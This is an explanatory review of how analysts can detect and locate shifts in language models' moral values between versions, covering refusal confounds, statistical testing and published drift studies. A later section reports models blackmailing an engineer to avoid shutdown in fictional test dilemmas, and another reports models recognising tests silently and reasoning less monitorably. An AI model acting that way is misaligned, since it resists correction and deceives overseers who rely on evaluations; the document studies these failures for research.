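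Most of GPT-4o's other answers to the original prompt were refusals or evasions. With either of the two successful rewordings, all four models said yes at least 94% of the time. So most of the apparent difference in values was a difference in when the models decline to answer. Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o-mini said yes to the trolley question even after he swapped the meanings of yes and no. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates a model's moral stance from its preferences for a particular answer position, word or verdict.

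Small changes to the case itself matter too. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), edits that pushed towards one verdict reversed 9% to 12% of verdicts, and changes of perspective reversed 21% to 27%. But a model's ranking of cases seems more stable than its answer to any one of them. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reworded each moral dilemma in a sample twice. The most common rating stayed the same across all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of the dilemmas, but the rank correlation between wordings was at least 0.87 for every model. An analyst could therefore look at which cases moved up or down relative to others, and give less weight to a shift that affects all of them.

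### A worked example with privacy

Suppose the analyst has 200 privacy prompts, half of them requests for help monitoring employees and half requests for help monitoring one's own children.

| Prompts | Old version refuses | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Employer monitoring | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Parental monitoring | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All privacy prompts | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 |

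A test of privacy as a whole shows no change, because the two changes cancel out. The analyst can find them only by listing the two kinds of monitoring separately or by searching for a split, for instance with a decision tree that predicts how the versions' answers differ. After such a search, the analyst should confirm the result on new prompts.

Suppose these are two entries in a list of 300 concepts. If the update changed nothing, testing each concept at the 5% level would produce about 15 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. A standard test for the difference between two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.000001 for employer monitoring and 0.00002 for parental monitoring, so both changes remain significant after the correction.

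These p-values assume that the prompts are independent. If the 100 employer prompts were ten wordings of each of ten scenarios, and the wording never affected the answer, the real comparison would be 6 refusals out of 10 against 9 out of 10. The p-value would then be about 0.3, which would not count as evidence of a change. A hundred different scenarios therefore provide much stronger evidence than a hundred paraphrases of a few scenarios.

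The analyst also needs to know how much a single version varies between days. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original trolley prompt twice, nine days apart, and its share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%, although OpenAI's system reported the same model version both times. He suspects a change in the safety filters or other software around the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that Claude models gave the same answer to identical prompts 97.5% to 98.8% of the time after two to four weeks, while a GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time after a few days. The safest approach is to query both versions in the same sessions and repeat the sessions on several days.

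If the changes hold up, their opposite directions rule out both a higher weight for privacy and a general tendency to refuse more, since neither would reduce refusals to parents. The analyst could next have both versions classify each case as an invasion of privacy or not. If the new version classifies fewer of the parental cases as invasions, the concept's coverage has changed. If the two versions classify the cases alike, the reasons for helping have probably changed instead. Parental responsibility may now count for more and employers' interests for less, in which case the update did not change how the assistant treats privacy.

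### How expressed values move during training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on when values change. The study followed four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions five times each, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o judged how likely each answer was to support, oppose or be neutral on the topic. A model's expressed value on a topic is the average of these probabilities, and drift is the difference in that average between two points in training.

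Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This stage shifted the model's values early, in a direction that depended on the data. Training on WildChat conversations raised the neutral share of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers on immigration by 0.38, and the model came close to its peak neutrality within the first 9% of training steps. Training on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 0.15. The datasets had similar slants, with 72% of the relevant examples neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca.

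The next stage is preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. With standard datasets, it generally caused small changes, but one algorithm, SimPO, raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. Bhatia and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they report little or no drift. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the two answers in most pairs differ in style but hardly in values.

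To check this, they made 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a value and the other opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, support for immigration rose by 0.53 with one algorithm, DPO, and by 0.15 with another, SimPO. Support did not change with PPO, which penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The same preferences can therefore change a value a lot or not at all, depending on the algorithm.

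The study locates changes only by topic, so opposite changes within a topic would cancel out, as they do in the privacy example. Five answers per question are also too few to test questions individually. Even if a model went from five supportive answers to none, the p-value would be about 0.008, and a Bonferroni correction for 550 questions requires a p-value below 0.0001.

Some of the drift may also be a change in wording. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the neutrality of WildChat's answers to GPT-3.5, which wrote them and often avoided taking sides. A model that copies this habit gives more neutral answers on immigration, but it may have learned only to avoid controversial questions.

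*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compares the reasons that OLMo 2 models give before and after preference optimization, using the gap between reasoning from consequences and reasoning from rules. The gap fell by 0.12 in the 32-billion-parameter model and by 0.15 in the 13-billion-parameter model, so both moved towards rules, while the smallest model tested moved the other way. This shows that the kind of argument changed, but not which moral questions the change affected.

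### Moral judgements across releases

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, come closest to measuring the weights in the formula. They gave 52 models between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios each, in which a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident and the model must choose who is spared. The scenarios vary nine attributes at random, including age, sex, number of people and whether pedestrians are obeying the law. For each attribute, the researchers calculated how much it changes the probability of being spared, averaged over the other attributes. A weight of 0.7 for the law means that the model spares law-abiding people 70 percentage points more often than lawbreakers.

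| Preference | Model | Earlier weight | Later weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding people over lawbreakers | GPT-3.5 | 0.7 | About 0 |
| Humans over pets | GPT-3.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Women over men | GPT-3.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.7 | 0.7 |

The last row shows a complete reversal, from favouring passengers to favouring pedestrians, between two releases with almost the same name. GPT-4 hardly changed between March 2023 and January 2024. Between Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, the smaller Haiku model went from favouring pedestrians to favouring passengers, while Sonnet moved in the opposite direction. A change in one model therefore doesn't imply the same change in another from the same family.

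These models are old, but the design is still useful because varying every attribute at random separates considerations that usually occur together. But its weights are averages, so if an update made the law matter more for adults and less for children, the overall weight could stay the same. An analyst could look for such combinations in the same data by fitting a decision tree or by calculating the weight of the law separately for each age group.

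Studies of newer models describe changes more broadly. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks. Scores changed by 8.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 expected by chance, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse. The chance estimate assumes that answers are independent, so the paper presents it as a guide to scale, not a significance test. Benchmark scores show only which tests had different results, not which prompts the models answered differently.

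*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially fewer requests than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. The study puts refusals in its least harmful category, so a version that refuses less can look more harmful even if its judgement of each case hasn't changed.

Moral answers have also become more decisive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that older models such as Llama 2 often gave an option a probability between 25% and 75%, while larger and newer ones such as GPT-5.1 mostly gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values expressed by GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more concentrated from one generation to the next, and also changed direction. A small shift in a concept's weight should therefore reverse only a few borderline answers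 in a decisive model, whereas in an indecisive one it would make many answers slightly more or less likely. So analysts testing a decisive model need fewer repeats of each prompt but more borderline prompts.

Kaplan reviewed several studies of deployed models, including one in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations with ChatGPT-5 reversed within two months, although the model name stayed the same. He notes that none of the studies reports the smallest change it could have detected. The studies in this section all measured changes in categories that the researchers had chosen beforehand, and none searched for the affected region.

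### How far do value changes spread?

Localization is most useful when an update changes some judgements and leaves others alone.

Anthropic's research has found both wide and narrow changes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well, but this reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

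A much smaller dataset, in which Claude advises people who face ethical dilemmas, produced a similar improvement. The AI has no tools and no decision to make for itself in these conversations, so the training changed behaviour in situations quite unlike those it covered. The model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

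Narrower training changed behavior in fewer situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make problems harder to detect without removing them.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues selected the methods that generalized best and judged them on a limited set of tests, while Lindsey describes what often happens. A third Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen,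 Wen and Kirchner, 2026), falls in between. AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and the best methods also reduced the targeted failure on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer conversations.

So value changes are sometimes local enough to locate, but the training data are a poor guide to their location. In the advice experiment, Claude rewrote the example answers to fit its constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of close to zero, although the training covered the same subject. An analyst could miss a change that spread by testing only prompts that resemble the training data, or overestimate a local change by assuming that it had spread.

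### Where would the concepts and prompts come from?

All the value studies above start from a list of topics or attributes, so an analyst who doesn't think of parental monitoring can't test for it. A longer list covers more concepts, but each change must then be larger to be significant. With 100 prompts per concept and 60 refusals by the old version, a single test at the 5% level requires a rise of at least 14 refusals. With 300 concepts and a Bonferroni correction, each test requires a rise of at least 24. More prompts per concept would make smaller changes in the refusal rate detectable in both cases.

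Comparing the versions' answers or internals can suggest concepts that nobody listed, such as the political features that distinguished Qwen from Llama. This only partly solves the problem, because the methods that compare outputs missed a model's planted assumption that its user is female. It is reasonable to use such methods to suggest concepts and then test those concepts on new prompts. People, or a model that stays the same throughout, should decide which prompts involve privacy.

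Even with a good list of concepts, the prompts may miss the inputs affected by a change. If a change affects one privacy prompt in 1,000, an analyst needs about 3,000 random privacy prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt. Agents that write their own prompts can search more efficiently, but they identify changed behaviour more easily than the conditions that trigger it.

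Those conditions may have little to do with values. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in one of the fictional dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The Claude 4 models also behaved worse when they could use tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely because most of the models' safety training consisted of conversations without tools. An assistant that refuses to explain how to read an employee's email might still search the mailbox if given access. The analyst should therefore vary the setting as well as the moral content.

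### Would the model give the same answers outside a test?

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. This especially affects comparisons between versions, because the new version may recognize tests more often than the old one. An apparent change in values could then come from the model recognizing more tests, and none of the three tests in the table would reveal this.

The model's written reasoning may not settle the matter, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so in writing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes make methods that read a model's internals more important for comparing new releases.

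An analyst can partly control for test recognition by writing each case in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that resembles an ordinary request. If the old and updated versions of the AI differ only on the test-like form, the change probably doesn't affect ordinary users. If they differ equally on both forms, test recognition is a less likely explanation. In a related finding, Kutasov and colleagues report that even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what it thinks than when asked what Claude thinks, so the analyst should use the same wording for both versions of the AI.

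### Is the located change good or bad?

Once a change in a model's values is found, someone has to choose a standard to judge whether it is an improvement. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto compared each model's weights with those of participants in the original Moral Machine experiment, and found that updates did not consistently bring models closer to them. Participants strongly preferred to spare the young, with a weight of 0.5, while the later versions of GPT-3.5 were almost neutral about age. By this standard the neutrality is a fault, but many people would defend it because they believe every life counts equally.

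Anthropic uses its constitution as a standard instead, which makes the company's intentions explicit but doesn't settle whether others should accept them. Users can also disagree about the same change. A bank that must monitor its traders' messages by law may object to the rise in refusals to employers, while a warehouse worker whose manager wants to track their phone at weekends may welcome it. Dividing the employer prompts by purpose would show whether the new version treats these two requests differently.
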